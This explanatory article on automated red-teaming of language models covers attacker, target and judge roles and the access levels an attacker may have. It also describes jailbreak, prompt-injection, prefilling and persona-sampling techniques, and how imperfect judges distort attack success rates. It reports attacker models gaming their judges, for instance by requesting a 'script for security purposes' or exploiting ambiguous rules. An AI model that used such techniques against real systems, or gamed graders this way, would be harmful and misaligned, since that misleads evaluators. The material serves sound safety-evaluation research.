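# Automated red-teaming with language models: what a red-team assistant needs to know about its target

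## What is a red-team assistant, and what can it be given?

Automated red-teaming is the use of one language model to find inputs that make another language model misbehave. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines red-teaming as a systematic search for a system's vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse, and says that in AI it often means looking for inputs that cause undesirable behaviour. People first did this by hand, and many still do, but handwritten test prompts are expensive, which limits their number and variety. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) pointed to this problem and had a language model write the prompts instead.

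A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next in a given text. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text, then tune it with example answers and ratings until it mostly behaves as they intend. Tuning can cover only a tiny part of what people might type, and the model usually still fails to behave as intended on some of the remaining inputs.

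The target is the model under test. The red-team assistant, or attacker, is the language model that writes inputs meant to make the target misbehave. An adversarial input is any input written or chosen for this purpose, and it can look harmless, like an innocent question that reliably draws an insult. The judge decides whether the target's answer counts as a failure, and it can be a person, another model or a very short program. Perez and colleagues give two examples, a classifier that recognises offensive replies and a few lines of code that check whether an answer contains a social security number.

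The usual score is the attack success rate, which has two easily confused meanings. Suppose an assistant writes 50 prompts and the target answers each one 10 times. If the judge records 20 failures among the 500 answers, the success rate per attempt is 4%. If those failures come from 15 different prompts, the success rate per test case is 30%.

Developers collect adversarial inputs both to find out how badly a model can behave and to train on them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes adversarial training as constructing inputs designed to make a model fail, then training the model to recognise and handle them. In a variant called relaxed adversarial training, the attacker can replace the full input with a description of a situation in which the target would misbehave.

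### The task as a commenter specified it in 2022

In spring 2022 Ought, the organisation behind the research tool Elicit, announced the *Prize for Alignment Research Tasks*. It offered between $200 and $2,000 for each good description of a task that a language model might do for a researcher in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. Some researchers thought AI systems could do a substantial share of alignment research before they became powerful enough to transform the world, while others thought this was hopeless. Ought suspected that the two sides might have different tasks in mind, so it asked for descriptions that specified the user, the inputs and the outputs, and included between two and twenty worked examples.

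One commenter submitted the idea of a red-team assistant, which gives a red-team researcher an input that causes the target to produce a bad output, such as an inaccurate, discriminatory or violent one. The researcher can give the assistant the target's parameters (the weights set by training), a description of the target's training process and architecture, or examples of the target's behaviour. The commenter's stated reason for the idea was that adversarial training, relaxed or not, may be an important part of many approaches to alignment.

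Three instances follow, and they differ more than the short list of inputs suggests.

In the first, the assistant receives only a description. The target is a language model from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that writes fiction without describing scenes where people are harmed. The assistant has to write a story prompt that draws a violent continuation, and the commenter's sample answer is a single sentence in which the narrator fires a gun at a man. Someone who knows only the model's purpose can write this sentence by asking what would be hardest for such a model to handle, then making violence almost the only natural way to continue the story.

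The target in the second example is InstructGPT, an OpenAI model tuned to follow instructions while being helpful, honest and harmless. Being harmless included not suggesting illegal acts. The assistant receives both the weights and a description, and the sample answer is a plain request for help with a burglary, which anyone could have written without seeing the weights. The example therefore shows that an assistant can be given more than one kind of input at once, but it doesn't show what the weights are for.

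The third target gives career advice to people in the effective altruism community, a movement concerned with doing the most good with limited resources. The assistant sees examples of the target's past advice, though the commenter left them out. The sample answer is a message from someone who fears that advanced AI will end in catastrophe, would do anything to delay it, and has military training with rifles and explosives. The message hints at violence but doesn't ask for anything improper. The target fails if it encourages violence, or perhaps if it misses the hint and suggests jobs that use those skills. Sensible people could disagree about whether a given reply was bad advice, whereas they would be unlikely to disagree about a burglary guide.

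The commenter does not report running any of the three prompts on its target, so they are best read as illustrations. Under the specification, though, the outputs should ideally be real examples that make the model, "or a past iteration thereof", fail. Past versions are included because a developer who has repaired a fault can no longer demonstrate it on the current model, but the old prompt and the old model together still make a verified example. Developers accumulate many of these. Training an assistant on them depends on transfer, meaning that an adversarial input found on one model also works on another, or at least that the skill of finding such inputs does. OpenAI tried this on a large scale four years later. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training an attacker against a suite of OpenAI's own past models, up to and including GPT-5.5, with about as much computing power as the company had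 used for the same stage of training its recent production models.

Ought expected language models to do parts of such tasks within larger workflows, rather than to do whole tasks well on their own. This was already too cautious for red-teaming, because Perez and colleagues had published a working pipeline in February 2022. One model wrote the test questions, the target replied, and a classifier picked out the failures. Their method did not require access to the target's internals. The commenter added a choice of inputs, which raised the question of what an assistant gains from each.

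### The task as a formula

Write $p_t(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the target returns the answer $y$ to the input $x$. Write $r(x,y)$ for the judge's verdict, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Let $X$ be the set of inputs that the assistant may use. The probability that the target fails on $x$ is then

$$F(x) = \sum_y p_t(y \mid x)\, r(x,y),$$

and the assistant's task is to find an $x$ in $X$ that makes $F(x)$ large. It rarely has to find the largest value. For a developer who can tolerate one failure in a million, an input with a failure rate of one in a hundred is already bad news.

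Research groups have posed narrower and wider versions of the same search. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) first fix an exact answer and look for the prompt that makes it most probable, which is the formula with a judge that accepts only one string. They then allow any answer that meets a criterion stated in ordinary language, with a second model to check. In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let $x$ be a series of messages with the target's replies in between. They also look for a distribution of inputs instead of a single one, since many usually work. Developers will mostly prefer a distribution, because they may learn little about how widespread a fault is from a single failing prompt.

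A careless choice of the set $X$ can make the whole exercise worthless. If $X$ includes any text, an attacker can easily get a bad sentence out of a model by including it in the prompt and asking the model to repeat it. Li and colleagues found that some of their attackers settled on this trick, which counts as a success under the formula but reveals almost nothing about the target. They responded by rewarding varied prompts, and they also rewarded fluency because such searches can end in gibberish. Perez and colleagues also required well-formed natural language, because they wanted to find failures that real users might run into.

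Each kind of access gives the assistant information about a different part of the formula. Example transcripts are pairs of $x$ and $y$ that somebody else chose. They provide a few draws from $p_t$, on inputs the assistant might not have tried. With live queries, the assistant picks $x$ and gets back a draw of $y$, so it can estimate $F(x)$ by repeating the query. The estimate is poor when failures are rare. If the target fails on a given input one time in a thousand, a thousand queries will miss the failure with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%.

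Token probabilities help with exactly that. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken after the ones before it:

$$p_t(y \mid x) = \prod_k p_t(y_k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1}).$$

An assistant that can read these numbers can therefore pick a bad answer and compute how likely it is without waiting for the target to produce it. It can compute single terms of the sum but not $F(x)$ itself, because there are too many possible bad answers to add up. An interface that returns only the few most likely tokens gives the assistant even less information.

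An attacker who has the weights has the function $p_t$ itself, and can compute every quantity above. The attacker can also compute gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would raise or lower the probability of a chosen answer. The other kinds of access only allow the attacker to try an input and observe the result.

A description of the training can suggest which regions of $X$ are worth searching, because training data and methods leave characteristic gaps, but it doesn't supply any term of the formula. A statement of the intended behaviour helps determine what $r$ should be.

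### Who has which kind of access

In security engineering, an attacker with black-box access sees only what a system returns, while one with white-box access can read its internals, which for a language model are the weights and the activations (the intermediate values the model computes on the way to an answer). In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the typical white-box investigator is the model's owner, and the typical black-box investigator is an outside regulator or an incident team that arrives afterwards. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often have only black-box access too, meaning that they can query the model and sometimes see its written reasoning, but cannot examine its internals.

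| What the assistant receives | What it reveals of the formula | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Example transcripts | Some pairs of $x$ and $y$ that others chose | Firms that deploy a model and keep its logs; readers of published conversations |
| Live queries | Draws of $y$ for any chosen $x$ | Users of a public chatbot; outside evaluators and regulators |
| Token probabilities | The value of $p_t(y \mid x)$ for particular answers | The developer; users of interfaces that return them; some evaluators by arrangement |
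| Weights | The whole function $p_t$, with its gradients | The developer; anyone, if the developer has published the weights |
| Training description (separate from the scale above) | No term directly; hints about where in $X$ to look and what $r$ should be | The developer in full; outsiders in outline |

The first four rows are ordered from least to most access. The last row, a description of the target, is a different kind of knowledge, and however detailed, it doesn't provide the access in the first four rows. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls it "outside-the-box" access, which includes documentation, source code, training data and the findings of internal tests. The paper lists which evaluation techniques each kind of access permits. Someone with only the weights can run every attack on the list but cannot examine the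 training data, and someone with only the documents cannot run any test prompts.

Charnock and colleagues also treat access to a model and information about it as separate scales, and add the time allowed for testing as a third. They then combine the scales into three recommended levels, so that an evaluator with deeper access also gets fuller information. That is reasonable for audits, but it leaves no place for the first instance of 2022, in which the assistant has a description but no access to the model.

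"Grey-box" access falls between black-box and white-box, but the term means little without a list of what it includes. Two studies that both report grey-box attacks may have given their attackers nothing in common. Charnock and colleagues use the term for access to token probabilities, some internal activations and the right to fine-tune the model on one's own data. Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning as possible only with white-box access, or with an arrangement that lets evaluators run any process on the model without copying it. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, the grey-box investigator is a company that deploys somebody else's model and can see its logs and system prompts but not the model's internals. Definitions of "white-box" vary too. That paper includes the training data, whereas *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) typically does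 not.

### The fiction writer as a toy target

The first of the 2022 instances makes a convenient toy example, since its failures are easy to recognise and do no harm. The toy target is a single language model that receives a three-sentence story opening and adds one sentence. Its developers have tuned it never to write a sentence in which a character gets hurt. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the real system, built at Redwood Research, which paired a story generator with a classifier that filtered its sentences. The judge is a reader who decides whether anybody is injured in the new sentence. $X$ contains every three-sentence opening in ordinary English in which nobody has yet been hurt or attacked. This excludes openings that already contain the kind of harm the target is meant to avoid.

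For example, an opening might describe Ana carrying a full pot of soup down the cellar stairs after the light has gone out, while her brother calls from below. In most of the target's continuations, she reaches the bottom safely. If she slips and scalds her arm in 3 out of 100 continuations, $F(x)$ is 0.03.

An assistant with old transcripts might not find Ana's story in them, but could notice that the target's closest calls tend to happen in kitchens. With live queries, it can submit the opening, read the result, change the stairs to a ladder and submit it again. With token probabilities, it can see how likely "slips" was even when the target wrote "steps". With the weights, it can calculate which word of the opening to change to make "slips" more likely. An assistant that has only a description of the target, but learns from it that every injury in the tuning data came from a fight or a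 weapon, has good reason to try stairs and hot soup before seeing any of the target's output.

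## What must the assistant be told, whatever its access?

An assistant with the full weights of the toy fiction writer can compute how likely any sentence is after any opening, but even this access supplies only $p_t$ in the formula. The assistant still can't tell that "she slips and scalds her arm" is a failure while "she drops the pot and swears" is not, because that depends on what the developers wanted, which the weights reflect only imperfectly. Somebody has to tell the assistant which failure to look for, how to score an answer, and which inputs count as legitimate attacks. The first two determine $r$, and the third determines $X$.

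The scoring rule is different from the failure it is meant to detect, though the two are easily confused. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) separates the success criterion, which defines what counts as bad behaviour, from the judge, which stands in for it in practice. For the fiction writer, the criterion is that a character gets injured. A simple judge would be a script that searches the new sentence for words like "burn" and "blood". It would miss a broken wrist and wrongly flag a mention of burnt toast. Better programming can reduce such errors but can't repair a poor criterion. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a rule that counts any answer containing the word "hibiscus" as a failure, which a program could apply perfectly even though the rule has nothing to do with safety.

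### From a goal in plain words to an attack

In many earlier systems, a ready-made classifier defined the failure by default, because the attacker learned to look for whatever the classifier flagged. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) point out in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* that an attacker that learns from a general content-safety classifier may elicit only profanity, even if the classifier recognises many other harms. They wanted an attacker that accepts a goal in plain words, including one that was absent from its training and had no good classifier at the time.

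They took their goals from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models. For each kind of misbehaviour, garak has a set of known prompts and a detector, which is often a short program that searches the answer for a pattern. The team left out the prompts altogether and kept the detectors for the final test. Their pipeline starts from a description of the goal:

1. A large model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, reads the goal and writes 100 specific examples of it, along with 20 ways to disguise such a request, for instance as academic research.
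2. The same model writes a rubric of five yes/no questions about the target's answer, worded so that "yes" means the target has misbehaved.
3. A template combines the goal, one example and one disguise into an instruction for the attacker, which is a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B.
4. The attacker writes an attack in a fixed format, the target answers it, and a judge model applies the rubric to the answer.
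5. The attacker's reward is −0.2 if its output contains no readable attack, 0 if the attack fails and 1 if it succeeds.
6. Reinforcement learning, a method that makes a model's better-rewarded outputs more likely, updates the attacker's weights.

For the toy target, the goal might be to get a character hurt. The example might be a cook burning a hand, and the disguise might be a story for a kitchen safety leaflet. One of the five questions might be whether anyone in the new sentence is physically injured.

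The small penalty in step 5 is useful early in training, when few attacks succeed. If unreadable outputs and failed attacks both earned 0, the attacker would have little reason to learn the format.

The training set had 36,220 instructions, with another 100 for choosing between versions of the attacker. Most of the 15 training goals the paper lists are kinds of offensive speech, such as insults, threats and slurs, but they also include product keys for Windows 10. Padmakumar and colleagues tested the attacker on 1,000 further instructions for these goals and on 29,400 for goals it had never trained on. They chose the held-out goals because content-safety data rarely covers them. These goals include malware, control codes that can interfere with a user's terminal, code that exploits a common template engine, and Python, Ruby or Rust code that imports packages that don't exist.

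Researchers trained separate attackers against Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12b-it and Mixtral-8x22B, then tested them on the first two. The attacker that did best on the validation set had been trained against Gemma. On the training goals, 85% of its attacks succeeded, compared with 33.89% for Qwen3-8B before any training. On the held-out goals, its average success rate was 29.35%, compared with 20.87% before training. An attacker trained against Qwen3-8B reached 37.8% on the held-out goals but had done worse on the validation set.

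Comparing the 85% with the 29.35% doesn't measure how much skill the attacker lost on new goals, because the judge changed along with the goals. A larger model judged attacks on the training goals, using the same kind of rubric used to reward the attacker, while garak's detectors judged attacks on the held-out goals. It is more informative to compare trained and untrained attackers on the held-out goals, where the gain was 8 to 17 percentage points. This is encouraging, but all the results come from single runs, so nobody knows how much of the gain would remain if the experiments were repeated.

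The averages also hide some goals on which no attack succeeded, whether or not the attacker had been trained. The team traced this to the wording of the goals. In one case, the detector checked for an image whose web address would leak personal data, but the generated instructions never made clear that the answer had to contain an image. The attacker was therefore trying to cause a different failure from the one the detector checked for, and no amount of access to the target would have fixed this.

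Malware was hard to score for a different reason. The detector marked many answers as harmless even though they contained code, because its patterns recognised Python poorly and did not cover PowerShell. In other cases, the target refused the exact request but supplied some related code. Padmakumar and colleagues say only a security expert could judge how dangerous such an answer is.

### Satisfying the judge without finding a failure

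An attacker under training will exploit any difference between the judge and the criterion if that is easier than finding a real failure. Padmakumar and colleagues saw this in early experiments that used a single goal and took the reward directly from a garak detector. The malware detector only checks whether the answer contains code, because it is nearly impossible to decide whether code is malicious without knowing who will run it and why. The attacker learned to ask for a "script for security purposes" and was rewarded when it received code, though an ordinary administrator might have made the same request.

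They found no significant cases of this in the later version with many goals and rubrics, and they credit the detailed instructions and the varied judging. Their explanation is plausible, but the later version changed the goals, instructions and judge at once, so the experiments don't show which change helped.

An ambiguous rule can cause the same problem even when the judge is a program that works as written. In one example in *GPT-Red*, the developer's instructions forbid emojis, symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asks for a reply in Chinese. The grading program treats the Chinese characters as forbidden symbols and records a failure, though most people would say the target had done nothing wrong. OpenAI's researchers call these "edge case" prompts and say they are a common trick of their attackers. The toy target's judge has the same weakness if it searches for the word "hurt", because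 an opening about a sad letter may lead to the sentence "It hurt to read."

A more precise rule helps with such cases, but a developer also needs to limit the attacks. Much of OpenAI's work concerned prompt injection, in which someone plants an instruction in text that a model reads, such as a web page, to make it depart from what its user or developer asked. A real attacker might control part of one web page but not the search tool that fetched it, so OpenAI let its attacker change only one tool result or a small set of unprivileged files. Programs and language models checked each attack, for example its length or whether it matched the format expected of a tool result, and invalid attacks earned a reward of 0. If the attacker replaced an image, the new one had to keep the facts the target needed for its original task.

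OpenAI added two filters for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with a request it should refuse. One rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation, because the user learns nothing new from the answer. Asking the target to repeat a bad sentence is much the same trick. The other filter rejects attacks that don't look like plausible user conversations.

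The plausibility filter is more debatable. Excluding gibberish makes sense if the developer is worried about ordinary users stumbling on a fault, but it may throw out real attacks if the worry is deliberate misuse, because a determined criminal doesn't need to sound plausible. The right limits depend on whom the developer is worried about, which the assistant can't work out from the target.

### When most recorded successes are mistakes

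Judges also make errors that nobody is trying to exploit, and these matter most when real failures are rare. OpenAI replayed human-written prompt injections against its model GPT-5.6, and the only recorded success turned out to be a grading mistake.

Suppose an assistant makes 10,000 attacks and 1% of them succeed. The judge catches 90% of the real successes and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Judge records a failure | Judge records no failure | Total |
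|---|---|---|---|
| Target really failed | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Target behaved properly | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The reported attack success rate per attempt is 5.85%, almost six times the true rate. The judge's recall, the share of real failures it catches, is 90%. Its precision, the share of its recorded failures that are real, is 90 out of 585, or about 15%.

The judge is still useful to somebody who only wants to find a real failure. Reading roughly 18 randomly chosen flagged answers gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The judge is much worse for training an attacker, because 85% of the rewards would go to attacks that achieved nothing.

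If the error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the true rate. Write $t$ for the share of real failures that the judge catches, $f$ for the share of proper answers that it wrongly flags, and $\alpha$ for the true success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected reported rate as

$$R = t\alpha + f(1-\alpha), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \alpha = \frac{R-f}{t-f}.$$

With the numbers above, this is $(0.0585 - 0.05)/(0.9 - 0.05) = 0.01$, which is correct. But the result is very sensitive to $f$. A developer who measured $f$ as 5.5% instead of 5% would estimate a true rate of about 0.4%.

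A quicker correction is to multiply the reported rate by the judge's precision. Gao (2026) recommends this in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* for classifiers that flag too much. In the example, this correction gives 0.9%, which is slightly low because it ignores the ten failures the judge missed. The precision has to be measured on similar answers, though. On a test set where half the answers are bad, the same judge would have a precision of about 95%, and multiplying by that would leave the inflated 5.85% almost unchanged.

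Gao tested four small open judges on 596 answers that people had already labelled, about 45% of them as harmful. One judge was the HarmBench benchmark's purpose-built classifier, and the other three were general chat models given a short grading instruction. The last column below is calculated from Gao's figures.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
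| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The same answers could therefore support either a claim that the targets fail half the time or a claim that they hardly ever fail. Even the classifier, which did best, wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless answers. If it kept those error rates on a target that fails 1% of the time, only about 6% of the answers it flagged would be real failures.

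Gao did not tune the grading instruction, so better wording might have helped the chat models. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) gives this some support, as it found that resistance to manipulation depends heavily on the prompt template and the choice of judge model. But one weakness of the chat models is hard to explain by wording alone. When Gao put a one-sentence refusal before a harmful answer and left the rest unchanged, between 39% and 88% of their correct verdicts flipped to "harmless". An assistant with such a judge could abandon a successful attack because the target's answer began with a refusal. The added refusal almost never changed the classifier's verdicts, but an attack that used the classifier's weights flipped 21 of 30 confident ones.

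In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) tested judges on answers produced under attack, which can read very differently from the ones developers use to validate judges. They collected more than 6,000 human labels on answers from four target models. When half the answers in a sample were harmful, many judges were right little more than half the time. Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them were wrong.

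These results probably make judges look worse than they are in everyday use. People labelled only the answers that a first judge had flagged as harmful, which removed the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The paper also reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless answers but swaps their percentages, so it is unclear how often that first judge was correct. It still seems safe to conclude that a judge's score on ordinary test data is poor evidence of how it will do on answers that an attacker has drawn out.

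A target can also share a blind spot with the model that helped train it. Developers often train a target on scores from a reward model, which learns to imitate human preferences. In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues look for cases in which the target gives a harmful answer and the reward model scores it highly. A developer who also used that reward model to judge the target's answers would miss these failures. Liang and colleagues use a separate judge, then repair the reward model before retraining the target with it.

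### Why success rates from different papers rarely compare

Even with a perfect judge, the number of attempts can determine which attack looks better. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison on Llama 2 13B Chat. Generation Exploitation, which varies the settings for sampling answers, had scored 89%, and GCG, which uses gradients to choose text to add to the prompt, had scored 31%. But Generation Exploitation had 392 answers to choose from for each request, while GCG had one. An input that works one time in a hundred has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

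They then took 160 requests from another study and sent them unaltered to Llama 2 7B Chat, sampling 50 answers to each with increased randomness. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best purpose-built attack in that study reached 88%, under a somewhat different judge. A sophisticated attack should probably have to beat this baseline before anyone claims that it works.

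Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of proper answers, and its errors are independent, then a target that never fails has a 92% chance of at least one recorded failure in 50 tries. Schwinn and colleagues found a real case with Best-of-N, an attack that makes many small random changes to a prompt and keeps the most harmful-looking answer, using up to 10,000 tries on one request. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of the attacks they tested, but the lowest after they corrected for the judge's precision.

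Papers also differ in how they combine attempts. The success rate in *GPT-Red* is the share of test cases in which at least one attack works. In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) count a prompt as successful only if all five sampled answers are harmful. A prompt that works half the time has a 97% chance of working at least once in five attempts, but a 3% chance of working all five times.

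Using the same judge for every target does not guarantee a fair comparison, because the judge may make different errors on different targets. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case in which two targets each fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On one target, the judge catches 76% of failures and wrongly flags 16% of proper answers, so the expected reported failure rate is 46%. On the other, it catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 30% of proper answers, so the expected rate is 60%. They recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each target and each kind of attack.

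The choice of goals matters just as much. The 160 requests above were supposed to violate the usage policies of major AI companies, but one of them asks how the subscription model of adult websites works. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. A high success rate on such a list therefore partly reflects appropriate answers to acceptable requests.

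Researchers also disagree about what counts as a harmful answer. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the target tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave would not have worked. Others count only answers that would help a wrongdoer. Under this stricter criterion, the same attacks succeed less often.

### Measuring how varied the attacks are

An assistant could get a high success rate by finding one trick and repeating it with small changes. This is of little use to a developer who wants to know what else is wrong with the target. Padmakumar and colleagues measured variety with a model that turns each attack into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For two embeddings $u$ and $v$, the cosine similarity is

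$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The score for a set of attacks is the average over all pairs, and a lower score means more variety.

Average similarity can hide repetition. If a set contains 50 copies of a story about hot soup and 50 copies of an unrelated story about a ladder, with a similarity of 0 between the two stories, its average is about 0.5. A set of 100 different kitchen accidents, each with a similarity of 0.5 to every other, gets nearly the same score but gives the developer far more to work with.

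Hu and colleagues use several measures instead. They count a successful prompt only if it shares few pairs of neighbouring words with the successes already found, which would reduce the soup and ladder set to two. They also group up to 1,000 successful prompts by meaning and count the topics. Their goals are 14 broad safety policies rather than a fixed list of requests, and they work in eight languages. Coverage is the share of the 112 combinations of policy and language in which 10,000 generated prompts include more than 1,000 distinct successes. This measure is coarse because a combination with 999 distinct successes is treated the same as one with none.

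Their last measure, fidelity, estimates how much the attacks resemble what real users type. A small language model trained on real user prompts computes the perplexity of each text, a measure of how unexpected its words are. Fidelity is the perplexity of real prompts divided by that of the generated ones, averaged over the policies. Hu and colleagues treat a higher ratio as a closer resemblance, although a ratio above 1 would mean the attacks were more predictable than real prompts.

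Coverage, diversity and fidelity conflict when computing power is limited. Relying on a few strong tricks raises coverage but lowers diversity, and using phrases that no user would write can raise both but lowers fidelity. Hu and colleagues suggest favouring coverage for discovering risks, diversity for collecting training data, and fidelity for estimating how often a product will misbehave with real users.

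Rewarding variety directly during training has had mixed results. Padmakumar and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning made their attackers' successful attacks slightly less varied than the untrained model's. When they added a reward for differing from the untrained model's attacks, one attacker produced more varied attacks and did better on the held-out goals. With the settings that had otherwise worked best, the same reward made training collapse, and the attacker rarely succeeded even on the goals it had trained on.

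## What can it find by querying the target?

An assistant can begin to search once it has a goal, a judge and a set of permitted inputs. People use "black-box" for nearly any search without the target's weights, which covers three situations that differ a good deal in what the assistant can learn.

In the most restricted one, the assistant has only a fixed set of example transcripts and can't follow up any pattern it finds. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, gave an investigating model 50 saved conversations with each target. An automated auditor called Petri had held about 318 conversations based on 106 scenarios, and the researchers kept the ones a judge model rated most concerning or bizarre. Such a set can suggest kinds of failure but not how common they are, because the selection removed most of the ordinary answers. (The investigator could also chat with the target,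 so this was not a test of transcripts alone.)

When the assistant can query the target live, it writes an input and gets text back. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) describes a typical setup, in which the attacker has a limited number of attempts for each goal and each attempt may contain several messages. The attacker also controls two helper models, one to write attacks and one to judge the answers.

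A richer interface may also return token probabilities or let the assistant change the text that the target continues. With the probabilities, the assistant can check how likely a bad answer was.

### Changing the text that the target continues

A chat model receives a conversation as one text, with markers that show whose turn it is. The interface normally adds these markers and ends the text where the model's turn starts.

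Prefilling means writing the first words of the target's answer and letting the target continue. For the fiction writer, the assistant might submit the story of Ana on the dark cellar stairs and begin the new sentence with "She missed the step and". This opening rules out most of the safe endings, so the target may describe an injury it would otherwise have avoided.

A failure after a prefill is weaker evidence than a failure without one. Suppose the target hurts Ana in 60% of its continuations of the prefill, but would write the prefill itself in only 1 of 1,000 answers. Failures that begin with the prefill then add only 0.0006 to $F(x)$, the probability that the target fails on the original opening. An assistant with access to token probabilities can calculate this. Without them, it can still measure the 60%, but would need thousands of ordinary queries to estimate how often the target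 writes the prefill.

In user persona sampling, the red-team assistant ends the prompt with a marker that opens the user's turn, so the target writes the next user message instead of an answer. The fiction-writing model might produce openings like those in its tuning data. If many of them involve fights, that is a clue to which dangers the developers had in mind. Sheshadri and colleagues include this technique because a model may reveal things when writing as a user that it was trained to hide when answering as an assistant.

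In raw text completion, the assistant leaves out the chat markers, and the target continues a piece of text as it did in its first stage of training. The assistant could begin an imaginary test report on the fiction writer and let the target complete a sentence about the writer's most common fault. The target may make something up, so the assistant has to test whatever it gets.

These techniques can be useful together. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), the researchers let a model answer once, then write the start of the user's next message, for instance a doubt about the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues built versions in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time, so the investigator doesn't have to think of them one by one.

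### How many blind tries a rare failure takes

The simplest way to use live queries is to send many different prompts and wait for a failure. If a share $p$ of prompts causes one, the chance of seeing at least one failure in $n$ independent tries is $1-(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 95% gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

If 1 prompt in 10,000 causes a failure, the assistant needs about 30,000 tries to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A developer who sees no failures in 1,000 tries can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000 for prompts like the ones in the test.

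Testing a target with 30,000 ordinary queries is poor protection for a popular product. If the target fails on 1 in 10 million such queries, the test has a 0.3% chance of revealing a failure, but a billion queries would produce about 100 failures.

Targets usually answer with some randomness, so $p$ is the average of $F(x)$ over the prompts. An average of 1 in 10,000 could mean that the target always fails on one prompt in 10,000, or that it fails 1% of the time on one prompt in 100. Blind sampling takes equally long to find the first failure in both cases. An assistant that can recognise promising prompts would do much better in the second case, because it could use its remaining queries on them.

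Token probabilities are one way to recognise them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the probability of a specific harmful answer, or of one revealing keyword within it. Each measurement takes a single pass through the model, but the probability of one answer can be far below $F(x)$. The keyword measure gives higher probabilities, but it assumes an attacker can prefill the words before the keyword.

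Jones and colleagues then used these measurements to forecast the worst prompt in a much larger set. They assume that, for large $n$, $-\log_{10} Q(n)$ shrinks by the same factor each time $n$ grows tenfold, where $Q(n)$ is the failure probability that only 1 prompt in $n$ exceeds. For example, if the worst 1 in 100 prompts have a failure probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and the worst 1 in 1,000 have at least $10^{-4}$, then $-\log_{10} Q(n)$ has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. Two more tenfold increases in $n$ take it to about 2.67 and then 1.78, so the forecast failure probability for the worst prompt in 100,000 is roughly 1.7%. Testing 1,000 prompts could therefore reveal the risk of a failure that none of them produced.

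Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Each forecast is based on the ten highest probabilities in the sample, which makes it sensitive to chance. The forecasts also assume that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, so they don't cover an attacker that changes its prompts after reading the answers.

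### Refining a prompt after each answer

PAIR is a well-known early attacker of this adaptive kind, which Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, ran as a simple loop:

1. The attacker reads the goal and writes a prompt, with a short note on what it is trying to improve.
2. The target answers the prompt without seeing any earlier attempts.
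3. A judge scores the answer.
4. If the attack failed, the attacker receives the prompt, answer and score, then tries again.

The loop needs only text from the target. For each goal, the team ran 30 copies of the loop for up to three rounds each, for a maximum of 90 queries.

When the target is the fiction writer, the attacker's goal is to get a new sentence in which somebody gets hurt. Suppose the attacker starts with an opening about Ben, who is chopping onions quickly while he watches television. The target writes that he puts the knife down and laughs at the screen, and the judge records no failure. The attacker concludes that a knife may be too obvious a danger and switches to an opening about Ana, who is carrying her pot of soup down the dark stairs. The target has her feel for each step and reach the bottom safely.

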